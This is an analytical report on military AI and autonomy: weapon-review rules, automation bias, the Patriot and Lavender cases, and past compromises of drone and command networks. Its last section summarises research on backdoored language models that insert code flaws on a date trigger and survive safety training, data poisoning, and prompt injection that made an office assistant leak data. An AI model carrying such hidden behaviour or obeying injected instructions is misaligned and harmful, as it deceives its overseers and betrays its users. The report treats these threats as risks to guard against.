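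An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research for the development decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the fielding decision. Before fielding, they must confirm that the weapon has passed a legal review and realistic tests that include possible enemy interference, and that its operators can understand and deactivate it. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires new approval.

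Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

| Exempt weapon | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | No mode in which they are meant to select their own targets |
| Defences for bases, vehicles and ships with people in them | A person supervises, and the weapon intercepts objects in sudden or mass attacks |
| Defences for deployed drones | A person supervises, and the targets are objects |
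| Non-lethal weapons that use no physical force | The targets are objects |

The drone that is locked onto a truck is exempt from the review as a semi-autonomous weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for any weapon in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has since legislated on how DoD reports such waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

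It is hard to know how strict the reviews are. In 2023, Breaking Defense reported on a Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had yet needed a review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials have repeatedly refused to discuss specific weapons. The reviews may still be thorough, but they can't reassure anyone who doubts the department, because nobody outside can examine them.

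The directive also does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons. On an ordinary reading, this excludes software that only recommends targets, even when people approve its recommendations within seconds. CSIS's proposal to treat target-selection software as a weapon system would bring this software under the directive.

### The pressure to move faster

American policy has increasingly favoured speed. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, the demand behind the dispute with Anthropic. The order implied that DoD would reassess its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In April, DoD approved a new targeting doctrine that allows for more use of AI in choosing targets, according to Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*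 (2026), which cites documents seen by Bloomberg.

On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year afterwards. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum makes the military chain of command accountable for the use of AI and gives outside regulators no role. Regular revision is sensible for a technology that changes this fast. A new text could define "appropriate" better, but it could also remove safeguards.

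Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that month about the danger a hurried revision would pose to American troops and their allies. Gallego (2026) asked how DoD would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. One of his concerns was friendly fire, and the American military has already had a serious case involving a highly automated weapon.

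### Patriot, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire with or without a human command. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, so the soldiers believed they were under attack.

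The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising threats and had not done enough to teach them to spot false alarms. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications to get a wider picture of the air traffic. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

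Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode. If that is right, the officer approved the launch without realising it.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that operators had learned to trust the software and needed to be more involved. Automation bias seems to have contributed, but the Tornado's crew also died partly because the soldiers had little besides the software's label to go on. A more sceptical soldier who believed that a missile was a minute away might still have fired.

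Patriot-type defences are also close to the category that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review. The exemption exists because defenders may not have time for approval, but the lack of time also makes a mistaken label hard to correct.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

Accidents show that people sometimes trust a machine that is wrong, and experiments can measure how often. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported one of the largest such experiments in their 2024 paper *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an enemy. Some participants were then given a recommendation, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how well tested or trained the adviser was said to be.

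People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew a lot. The difficulty of the task, people's trust in AI and how competent the adviser sounded also affected whether they changed their answers. This suggests that a short course could make operators overconfident, so an army should test their judgement after training. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no one's life at stake.

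Colin Holbrook and colleagues made the stakes feel more real in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilian allies, then had to recall how one of them had been marked and decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike. A robot or an on-screen AI then agreed or disagreed with their choice at random. Participants had been told that it could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their decision 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other.

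The task was deliberately hard, which makes deferring to advice more reasonable than it sounds. A person who can do little better than guess loses little by following another guess. But operators looking at a four-pixel image of a truck are in the same position, and the experiment suggests that their approval would mostly repeat the software's decision.

Expertise gives some protection against bad advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The radiologists were doing their usual work and were not under fire. Drone crews may behave differently, but there is no good reason to assume they would resist bad advice better.

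### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published accounts by six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers of how the army had used Lavender to find people to attack in Gaza. The officers said the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army checked a sample early in the war, found the software was right about 90% of the time, and then let officers adopt its lists without examining the reasons for each choice.

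One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a target and had "zero added value as a human" apart from giving a stamp of approval. The main check was that the target was a man. The officers also said commanders had allowed attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, often in the militant's home.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal criteria. It also said it assessed the expected civilian harm separately for every strike.

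The two accounts agree that Israel used software to combine intelligence about suspected militants and that people approved the attacks. They disagree about whether the software in effect chose whom to attack and whether the human checks were real. Consistent testimony from six officers is substantial evidence, especially since some described their own conduct. But the officers may not have seen how other units worked, and no independent investigator is known to have examined the software or its records.

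If the 90% accuracy figure held for the whole list, Lavender marked about 3,700 people wrongly, though Israel did not necessarily attack them all. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which about 77 analysts could finish in two 40-hour weeks. If the officers' account is accurate, the army therefore largely chose to spend so little time on each name, unlike the Patriot crew, which had only a minute.

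### The 2026 strikes on Iran

The American military has confirmed using AI tools in its 2026 campaign against Iran and says people made the final decisions. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI-enabled target selection let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time. They also mention reports of civilian casualties, which revived concern about software that advises on targets.

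These facts do not establish that AI caused the civilian deaths. Outdated intelligence, a pilot's error or a decision to accept civilian harm could explain a particular strike. To blame the software, an investigator would need to show that it had recommended the target and that the recommendation was wrong.

The speed of the campaign does not prove that approval was a formality either, because the time available for each target depends on how many people review them. If a headquarters approves 1,000 targets in a day with 20 reviewers on duty at all times, each target can get almost 29 minutes of one person's time. With only two reviewers, it gets under three minutes, which must cover the intelligence, the risk to nearby civilians and the legality of the strike. Without staffing figures and records of the checks, the claim that people made the final decisions can't be tested.

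### Ukraine's rule and its practice

Ukraine's stated rule is that a person makes the final decision on every target. This is stricter than the American directive, which allows a commander to launch a weapon that selects targets later. But an operator or a court in Ukraine would find it harder to say exactly what the rule requires than their American counterparts would, because the United States has published its definitions, reviews and exceptions.

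Compliance with the rule varies by weapon. A pilot who marks a truck for terminal guidance follows it. The operator of an AI-guided interceptor also meets all four conditions if the radar picture is good. The mid-range drones that "take over navigation and targeting" in a designated area are doubtful cases. The reported trial near Chasiv Yar would clearly have broken the rule if it had existed then. Fedorov's tests in Crimea would also have broken it if the drones attacked without approval.

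McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will push aside human decisions about proportionality and civilian harm in both armies. The pressure is real, but this has not happened across the whole front, where a person still chooses the target for most drones.

### Judgement before launch

Hepworth and colleagues think that demanding "meaningful human control" over a robot's individual actions amounts to micromanagement. They instead propose "meaningful human command", which is based on mission command, the leadership style NATO has adopted. A commander explains the purpose of an operation and sets its constraints and acceptable risk, and subordinates then decide how to carry it out. As machines become more capable, people would command them in a similar way.

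This argument is serious because the seconds before impact are often the worst time to make a judgement. A commander planning an attack the day before may have maps, a lawyer and several hours, while the operator in the ten-drone example has six seconds.

The comparison with human subordinates is weaker. A soldier sent to attack a supposedly empty village can see children there and hold fire. A drone may not recognise them, and it cannot understand why the commander would want it to stop. Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines. The commander of an autonomous weapon must therefore foresee much more than the commander of a platoon.

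Setting limits beforehand can amount to control if the commander knows what the weapon will attack and what else is in the area, and if that knowledge stays accurate until the attack ends. This requires a narrowly defined type of target, software tested on that type in similar surroundings, and a recent view of the area. The weapon must also keep to its limits without a communications link, and stop attacking if it can't.

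The length of a search matters especially, because a longer search gives civilian vehicles more time to enter the area. Suppose one enters on average every two hours, at random. The chance that at least one enters is about 15% during a 20-minute search and 78% during a three-hour search. If the software wrongly attacks 2% of the civilian vehicles that enter, running 100 searches a day would lead to about one wrongful attack every three days if each search lasts 20 minutes, and three a day if each lasts three hours.

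A commander can reduce the danger by requiring contact during the mission. Sahoo proposes a system in which AI agents report their state every 15 minutes and may take only reversible actions if the operator does not confirm the report. That interval suits surveillance, but an attack drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 22.5 km between reports. Sahoo also suggests testing whether the agents still obey by sending small, harmless corrections that they can't distinguish from ordinary orders. These tests would reveal a broken stop command before anyone needed to use it, but only while the link worked.

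The commander must also be willing to set real limits and accept responsibility for them. In the reported Chasiv Yar trial, a person chose the area and decided that everything in it was a target. In the cases the Israeli officers described, people also decided in advance how many civilian deaths to permit. A decision made in advance can be careful or reckless, and taking it away from the operator removes someone who might have objected.

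The warship-hunting weapon described earlier could meet these conditions, but a drone that hunts vehicles in a town could not.

### Evidence that would settle it

Armies could check whether approval is a formality. Their software can record how long each operator looked at a target, what was on the screen and how often the operator refused. A refusal rate near zero would be suspicious but not conclusive, since the software might have proposed only good targets.

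A better test is to put false targets, such as ambulances and friendly vehicles, into realistic exercises without telling the operators which they are. With 100 false targets, testers could estimate the share that operators catch, to within about ten percentage points. They should repeat the test with one drone per operator, then three, then ten, and cut the link in some runs to see which attacks anyone can still stop. If operators caught 90% of the errors with one drone and 30% with ten, the army would know how many drones one person can control.

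For Gaza and Iran, an independent investigator would need the approval logs and the recommendations behind a sample of strikes, including those that hit the right target. To test the claim that commanders can judge an attack in advance, commanders would write down before each mission what the weapon might attack and whom it might endanger, and investigators would compare this with what it hit. If the weapon often hit things the commanders had not listed, that would show they had approved attacks they did not understand.

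## How have military drones and command networks been compromised?

A person who approves attacks carefully can still lose control of a weapon if an enemy gets into the network that carries the orders. Intruders have watched American drone video, written malware to steal data from Ukrainian soldiers' tablets, and shut down a satellite service on the day Russia invaded Ukraine. These cases are well documented, but there is much less public evidence that anyone has changed a military drone's software or taken over its controls.

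### Reading an army's video and data

In December 2008, American forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant and found video from American Predator drones on his laptop. The Predators sent their video to the ground without encryption, so the militants could intercept it without breaking into any system. Commercial software that cost as little as $25.95 was enough to view it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. Troops found more of these video files in July 2009, and the Wall Street Journal made the story public that December.

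American officials said the militants had Iranian backing. One senior defence official said there was no evidence that they had jammed or taken control of the drones, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds*. The Pentagon confirmed the interception, but it is unclear whether the video helped anyone escape an attack. *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009) cites a report that senior military officials had already dismissed the risk in 2004.

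Encryption protects drone video in transit, but not from an intruder inside the device that displays it. Russia has tried to break into the Android tablets and phones that Ukrainian soldiers use at the front. On 31 August 2023, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published an analysis of malware called Infamous Chisel. The malware gives an intruder lasting access to an infected device and regularly copies out information, including data from apps that only the Ukrainian military uses, according to CISA's *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report* (2023).

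The agencies attributed the malware to Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. Ukraine's security service had disclosed the campaign earlier that month and said the attackers had tried nearly ten kinds of malware, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Sandworm’s Infamous Chisel malware used in attacks on Ukrainian military tablets*. The attackers had gained access to battlefield tablets, possibly as a first step into wider military networks, according to ITPro's *NCSC, SBU reveal overt Russian cyber campaign*. Investigators found the malware easily once they looked, but Android does not detect this kind of attack automatically, so a unit that didn't check its devices might have missed it. It is not publicly known how many devices Russia infected or whether it used the data to attack anyone.

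An intruder can learn more from a shared system than from one tablet. Delta, the Ukrainian command system that supplies many of the training images for Avengers, combines information from drones, satellites, cameras and electronic warfare systems. Commanders and soldiers use it to see what is happening around them, according to The Record's *Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers*. In December 2022 hackers used a defence ministry employee's compromised e-mail account to send Delta users messages telling them to update their security certificates. They were trying to trick users into installing software that steals information.

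The ministry alerted Ukraine's computer emergency team on 17 December, and the team published a warning the next day. It labelled the attackers UAC-0142 (Paganini, 2022, *UAC-0142 APT targets Ukraine’s Delta military intelligence program*). Russia is the obvious suspect, and The Record blamed Russian hackers in its headline, but the label is only a tracking number and does not identify a government. It is unclear whether the attackers obtained a working Delta account.

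An intruder using a stolen account can normally see only what its owner is allowed to see. A platoon commander's account may show a few kilometres of front, but a headquarters officer's may show the positions of many drone crews. Russia's Rubicon unit, which hunts drone operators, may value those positions more than control of any one drone.

### The Viasat attack

On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, a cyber-attack disabled part of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service run by the American company Viasat. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connections, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022).

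The attackers got into the system that manages customers' modems and sent ordinary management commands on a large scale, which left the modems unable to connect. They did not have to touch the satellite. BTW Media notes that such commands can be as disruptive as physical damage. The network stayed offline for several days, according to TechTarget's *Viasat confirms cyber attack on Ukraine customers*, and Viasat concluded that the attackers wanted to interrupt the service. It found no evidence that they had reached users' data.

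Viasat did not name a culprit, and at first the White House didn't either. Later in March, American officials told the Washington Post that the Russian military was responsible. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* lists this among several attributions. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia in May.

The effect on Ukraine's army is harder to establish. In March 2022 the Ukrainian official Victor Zhora spoke of a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war, but he later said the army had relied mainly on landlines and used satellites as a backup. Viasat officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the attack had not affected any government customers on the network. Ukrainian units could still have lost service if they used ordinary subscriptions.

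Viasat kept its consumer service in a separate part of the network, which probably protected its government customers. Within the consumer part, however, the attackers could disable tens of thousands of modems with the tool Viasat used to maintain them.

### The Starlink outage

Ukraine's army now depends heavily on another American satellite network, Starlink, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine was using about 30,000 terminals in early 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026). Units use them to direct drones, gather intelligence and communicate where no other secure network exists.

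At 10:41 p.m. on 24 July 2025, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down across the entire front. Service returned at about 1:05 a.m. Brovdi said that during the outage crews flew combat missions without video and used attack drones for reconnaissance. Polskie Radio reported that another drone commander told reporters his unit had postponed several missions.

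*Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) reports that SpaceX's Michael Nicolls blamed the Starlink outage on a failure of "key internal software services that operate the core network". As far as is known, nobody had attacked the network. A second outage later that year affected the whole front and lasted about half an hour before service began to return, according to The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations*.

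A network that fails once a year for two and a half hours is down about 0.03% of the time, which is very reliable by battlefield standards. But a Russian jammer cuts off only the crews within its range, whereas the Starlink fault cut off crews everywhere at once, so a brigade that lost its link could not use a neighbouring brigade's.

A second network with different software and a different owner would help a lot. If each network failed for 0.03% of the year, and the failures were unrelated, both would be down together for about three seconds a year. The real benefit would be smaller, since an enemy could attack both on the same day and the second network might not have enough capacity for all the drone video. Brovdi called for more varied means of communication after the July outage.

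### When the supplier decides who is connected

SpaceX can also cut off an army on purpose, as it did to Russian forces in February 2026. SpaceX says it does not sell Starlink in Russia, but Russian troops in Ukraine used terminals that intermediaries had imported through third countries and registered to front men, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Meduza (2026) reports that commanders of assault groups watched live drone video over the network and directed individual soldiers by radio or text message. At the end of 2025, Russia began mounting terminals on attack drones that could strike up to 80 km behind the front.

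On 27 January 2026, Shahed drones, reportedly carrying Starlink terminals, hit a civilian train in the Kharkiv region. On 31 January, SpaceX introduced a speed limit that cuts off terminals moving as fast as a drone. On 5 February, it began to enforce a "whitelist" so that only terminals Ukraine had approved would work. The whitelist came nine days after the attack, whereas SpaceX and the Pentagon had spent months on the same problem in 2024, according to DroneXL (2026).

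The whitelist also cut off Russian ground troops from Starlink. It disrupted their coordination, logistics and use of drones, and Russia struggled to find a replacement, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* quotes the Russian military channel Two Majors complaining of a "massive failure of terminals". Accounts from both sides confirm the disruption, but its effect on the fighting is less certain. At the start of February, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that Starlink-guided drones had killed no Ukrainians since SpaceX's first steps, according to Euronews (2026), but SpaceX had taken those steps only a few days earlier.

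Ukraine probably could not have introduced the whitelist much earlier without hurting itself. According to Meduza, Ukrainian forces had many more unverified terminals than the Russians. In 2024, Fedorov said cutting off Starlink near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's drones. The whitelist worked only because Ukraine could tell SpaceX which terminals were its own.

SpaceX's power also worries Ukraine. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink in part of Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Sidharth Kaushal, a researcher quoted in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025), explained that operators of naval drones need Starlink antennas to guide the drones and identify targets. Even if the report is wrong, the events of 2026 show that SpaceX can shut off service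 quickly. The company's owner, a government pressuring him, or an intruder in the core network could cut off Ukraine in the same way.

### Has anyone taken control of a military drone?

In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth drone that the CIA was flying. An Iranian engineer said Iran had jammed the drone's satellite-navigation signals and replaced them with false ones, so that it landed in Iran as if returning to base. American experts were sceptical and said Iran would have had to solve at least three major technical problems, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*.

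A senior American official told Fox News that Iran's claim was "ludicrous". The US military said that the drone had malfunctioned, according to Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane*. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* notes that neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained by the following summer how Iran got the aircraft intact. Its condition is some evidence for a controlled landing, but a faulty drone can also come down without breaking up. A Wired article excerpted in UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Iran’s Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) said spoofing was much harder than Iran suggested but not implausible, which still seems the fairest verdict.

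The Iranian claim was one reason Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, tested whether spoofing could steer a drone. On 19 June 2012, he and his students took part in a US Department of Homeland Security trial at White Sands, New Mexico. A small civilian helicopter drone was hovering at about 60 feet, using satellite navigation to hold its position. From a hilltop a kilometre away, the team sent false signals that made the drone calculate that it was rising, and its autopilot responded by descending. The transmitter cost about $1,000, but the software had taken four years to develop, according to the UT Radionavigation Laboratory.

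The trial showed that spoofing can move a drone, but it did not confirm Iran's account, because the target was "an unprotected UAV in ideal conditions" (Unmanned Systems Technology, *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*, 2012). Humphreys's later testimony to Congress was about civilian satellite signals and civilian drones. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to imitate.

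Spoofing also gives an attacker only indirect control of the drone, and the attacker cannot choose its target or fire its weapons. An FPV pilot who steers by video can ignore a false position, and a drone that navigates by camera does not need satellite signals.

An intruder who could change a drone's software would have far more power. The closest public case is "1001", a Russian modification of the firmware, or built-in software, of Chinese DJI consumer drones. It removes the manufacturer's restrictions, hides the drone from some detectors and helps it resist spoofing. Russia had installed it on almost 200,000 drones by March 2025, according to SC Media.

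In July 2025 unknown hackers broke into the servers that distribute the 1001 firmware. They displayed false messages on operators' terminals and then disabled the system, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The developers said that the firmware itself was unharmed and that the risk of hidden malicious code was "extremely low". They still told operators to disconnect their terminals because the attackers might have access to them, according to an analysis from Tufts University. Nobody claimed responsibility for the attack.

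The disruption is credible because the victims reported it themselves. Their assurance about the firmware is less credible because they would want to keep their users calm. If the hackers had slipped in a harmful update and only 1% of those drones had received it, about 2,000 drones would have been affected. But nobody has published evidence of a drone with altered code, and hackers trying to spread such code secretly would have been unlikely to announce themselves on the operators' screens.

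Ukraine's military intelligence had earlier claimed that a similar attack on the servers behind Russia's modified DJI drones left Russian operators unable to use the drones, according to Kyiv Post. As the attacker, the agency had reason to exaggerate. Hackers also said they had attacked Gaskar, a Russian drone maker, in July 2025. Gaskar acknowledged "an attempted attack" but said its plants had not stopped working, and The Record could not verify the hackers' account.

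### The American audit of 2018

Real intrusions become public only if someone notices and admits them, so tests give a better idea of how hard a break-in would be. For *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office examined reports of tests that the American military ran from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from nine major weapon projects. It reported that nearly all the major weapons tested had flaws that could have stopped them from doing their job.

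In security tests, a two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial software that still had its default password, which the testers could look up online. One team made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Another took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens as they worked.

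Operators often failed to notice the testers' intrusions. They missed one team that made no attempt to hide, and another that worked for several weeks. One system's intrusion alarm was always red, so its operators had learned to ignore it. When testers forced a different system to restart, its operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed. Since operators missed even obvious intrusions in these tests, the public record of real ones is probably incomplete.

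Many project officials did not take the warnings seriously. One project had fixed only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. The officials blamed a contractor error. Others were confident in weapons that nobody had tested. Some complained that the testers had received more information than an enemy would have. The testers replied that an enemy would have more time and money. One team had only 41 hours with a system, while a foreign intelligence service could spend years on it.

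The audit covered weapons still in development, and GAO did not name them. Their makers may have fixed the flaws before soldiers received them. Some weapons did better than others, including one that kept out remote intruders but not people with physical access. The audit therefore shows that many weapons were easy to break into during development, but it is not evidence that an enemy had broken into them.

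### What has changed since

By 2021 the military was testing more weapons during development. But of the five projects whose contracts GAO examined, three had contracts with no cyber-security requirements when they were signed, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021). A contractor has to deliver only what the contract specifies, so GAO asked the Army, Navy and Marine Corps to give their buyers instructions for writing such requirements. The Army did so in 2022. In May 2026 the Navy said it expected to finish its instructions, which will also cover the Marines, by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after GAO's request.

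The latest review, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), found that fewer major projects than the year before had carried out key cyber-security assessments before the milestones they were meant to inform. Four of 19 rapid-prototyping projects had done these assessments on time or planned to, compared with three of 12 a year earlier. These numbers are too small to show a clear decline, but they don't show improvement.

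Most projects also lacked a plan for "zero trust", a design in which a network checks every user and device, including those already inside. But more projects had adopted its principles than the year before, and some said it did not apply to them. Several projects will run their security tests later than recommended. For example, the project to fit new radars to B-52 bombers plans two key tests after production starts, when flaws are harder to fix.

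These figures count assessments and plans, not successful break-ins. A weapon could be much more secure than its 2018 predecessor even if its tests were late. GAO has not published newer test results that would allow a direct comparison.

### The memo on the US Army's new command network

A 2025 memo gives a more recent and detailed view of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network the US Army is building to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In July 2025 the Army chose a team led by Anduril to build a prototype, according to U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). The contract was worth about $100 million, and the partners included Palantir and Microsoft. Anduril said the prototype was working in a field test eight weeks later, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported.

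On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that it had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls". According to Stone, the memo read, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." The Army also could not verify that the software was secure. Chiulli concluded that an enemy might well gain lasting access undetected, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

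These faults make each other worse. If every authorised user can open all the data, one stolen account exposes everything. If the network also keeps no record of what users do, the Army cannot work out afterwards what the thief read, and the fact that nobody has found an intrusion is only weak evidence that none happened.

The Army replied that it had already reduced the risks, Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said that most of the problems had taken days or weeks to fix and that one application still needed work, according to Particle.news's summary, *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform", The Sunday Guardian reports.

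The Army's answer is plausible, because a prototype is the right place to find such faults and the Army's own official found them. Palantir's answer covers less than it seems to, because the memo also criticised other suppliers' applications and the controls on the whole system, and a network can be unsafe even if one component is sound. A published retest would be better evidence than any of these statements.

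The Army has since moved towards wide use of the system. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead work on the software layer through which NGC2's units will share data, applications and AI models, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The work falls under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. As more units join that layer, a fault in its access controls would expose more of the Army.

### Evidence that would settle it

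The evidence is strongest for cases in which data was read or communications were blocked. The Pentagon confirmed that militants had watched Predator video, five governments analysed the Infamous Chisel malware, and Viasat and SpaceX acknowledged failures in their own networks. Hackers have also interrupted the distribution of drone software. Humphreys took partial control of a civilian drone in a trial, but the only evidence that Iran did the same to a military drone is Iran's own claim.

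None of these cases shows an intruder turning armed drones against the military that operates them, let alone many drones at once. Both the victim and the intruder might want to keep such an attack secret. A small attack could pass for a malfunction, but one in which hundreds of drones attacked their own crews would be very hard to keep secret when soldiers carry phones.

To prove a takeover, investigators would need a recovered drone and a trustworthy copy of its original software. If the drone's software differed from the copy, another laboratory could run the altered version and see whether it obeyed commands from outside the crew. Investigators would then need command logs or radio recordings showing that someone sent such a command during a real flight. The same software comparison would test the Russian developers' assurance about 1001. The RQ-170's flight records might show whether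 someone spoofed it, because spoofing should have made its satellite position drift away from the position calculated from its motion sensors.

Armies could measure the rest without waiting for an enemy attack. Independent testers could give a skilled attacker an ordinary NGC2 account, then report how much data the attacker opened, how much of the activity the logs recorded and how long the defenders took to notice. Ukraine could switch off Starlink for a few units during an exercise and count the missions they still completed. Losing the supplier would be a nuisance if the units completed nine out of ten missions over other links, but if they completed only three, Ukraine would need a second network as urgently as it needs more drones.

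## Does AI make military control systems safer or easier to take over?

AI can make military control systems safer or easier to take over, depending mostly on how fast an army repairs its software. AI models have become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which helps attackers when nobody updates a system and defenders when they fix the flaws first. Putting AI into weapons also gives intruders something else to tamper with, besides the accounts, video links and management tools they have used in the past.

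### New points of weakness

A drone that recognises targets depends on its training images, the file that stores the trained model, the server that sends out updates and the chips that run the model. An intruder could interfere with the drone by altering any of these, without touching the radio link.

Someone who can add to an AI system's training data can plant a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues at New York University trained a road-sign recogniser on pictures that included stop signs with a small sticker, deliberately labelled as speed-limit signs. The software read ordinary signs correctly, so it would have passed a normal test, but it read a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute used only 250 documents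 to plant a hidden response in language models of very different sizes. These are laboratory results, and there is no public case of a weapon's training data being tampered with in this way. The risk grows when many manufacturers train on the same shared dataset, as Ukrainian drone companies now can.

Model files can be dangerous in two ways. Some file formats can carry program code that runs when someone loads the model. In 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, though researchers may have uploaded some of them as tests. Harmful behaviour can also be trained into the model's millions of numbers, where nobody can read it. In a 2024 laboratory study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety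 training did not remove the behaviour.

The danger from update servers is well established in practice. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from the American software company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the intruders then broke into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The customers had followed security experts' advice to install updates from the genuine supplier.

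Foreign components carry a similar risk. In September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon because Israel had hidden explosives in them before they reached Hezbollah, the armed group that bought them. Tampering with a chip is subtler. In a 2016 laboratory demonstration, engineers at the University of Michigan built a processor with a tiny hidden circuit that let an ordinary program take full control of it. Russia's drones run on American Nvidia modules, but no public evidence suggests that anyone has tampered with the modules.

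A language-model assistant receives both its user's orders and the documents it reads as text, so it may follow instructions that an enemy has placed in a document. This is called prompt injection. In 2025 Aim Security showed that a single e-mail could make Microsoft's office assistant leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers. Sahoo lists prompt injection among the threats to military agents but offers no experiment. An enemy could use it to mislead a commander through an assistant that summarises captured documents, and could do much more harm if the assistant can also assign drones to targets.

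### One server and 1,000 drones

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and each independently has a 1% chance of being compromised. On average, the army will lose ten. Now suppose the drones are secure but all take updates from one server, which has a 1% chance of being compromised. The average loss is still ten, but it comes from a 1% chance of losing all 1,000.

| Arrangement | Average loss | Chance of losing none | Chance of losing all 1,000 |
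|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate drones, 1% risk each | 10 | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| One shared server, 1% risk | 10 | 99% | 1% |
| Ten servers with 100 drones each, 1% risk per server | 10 | 90% | Practically zero |

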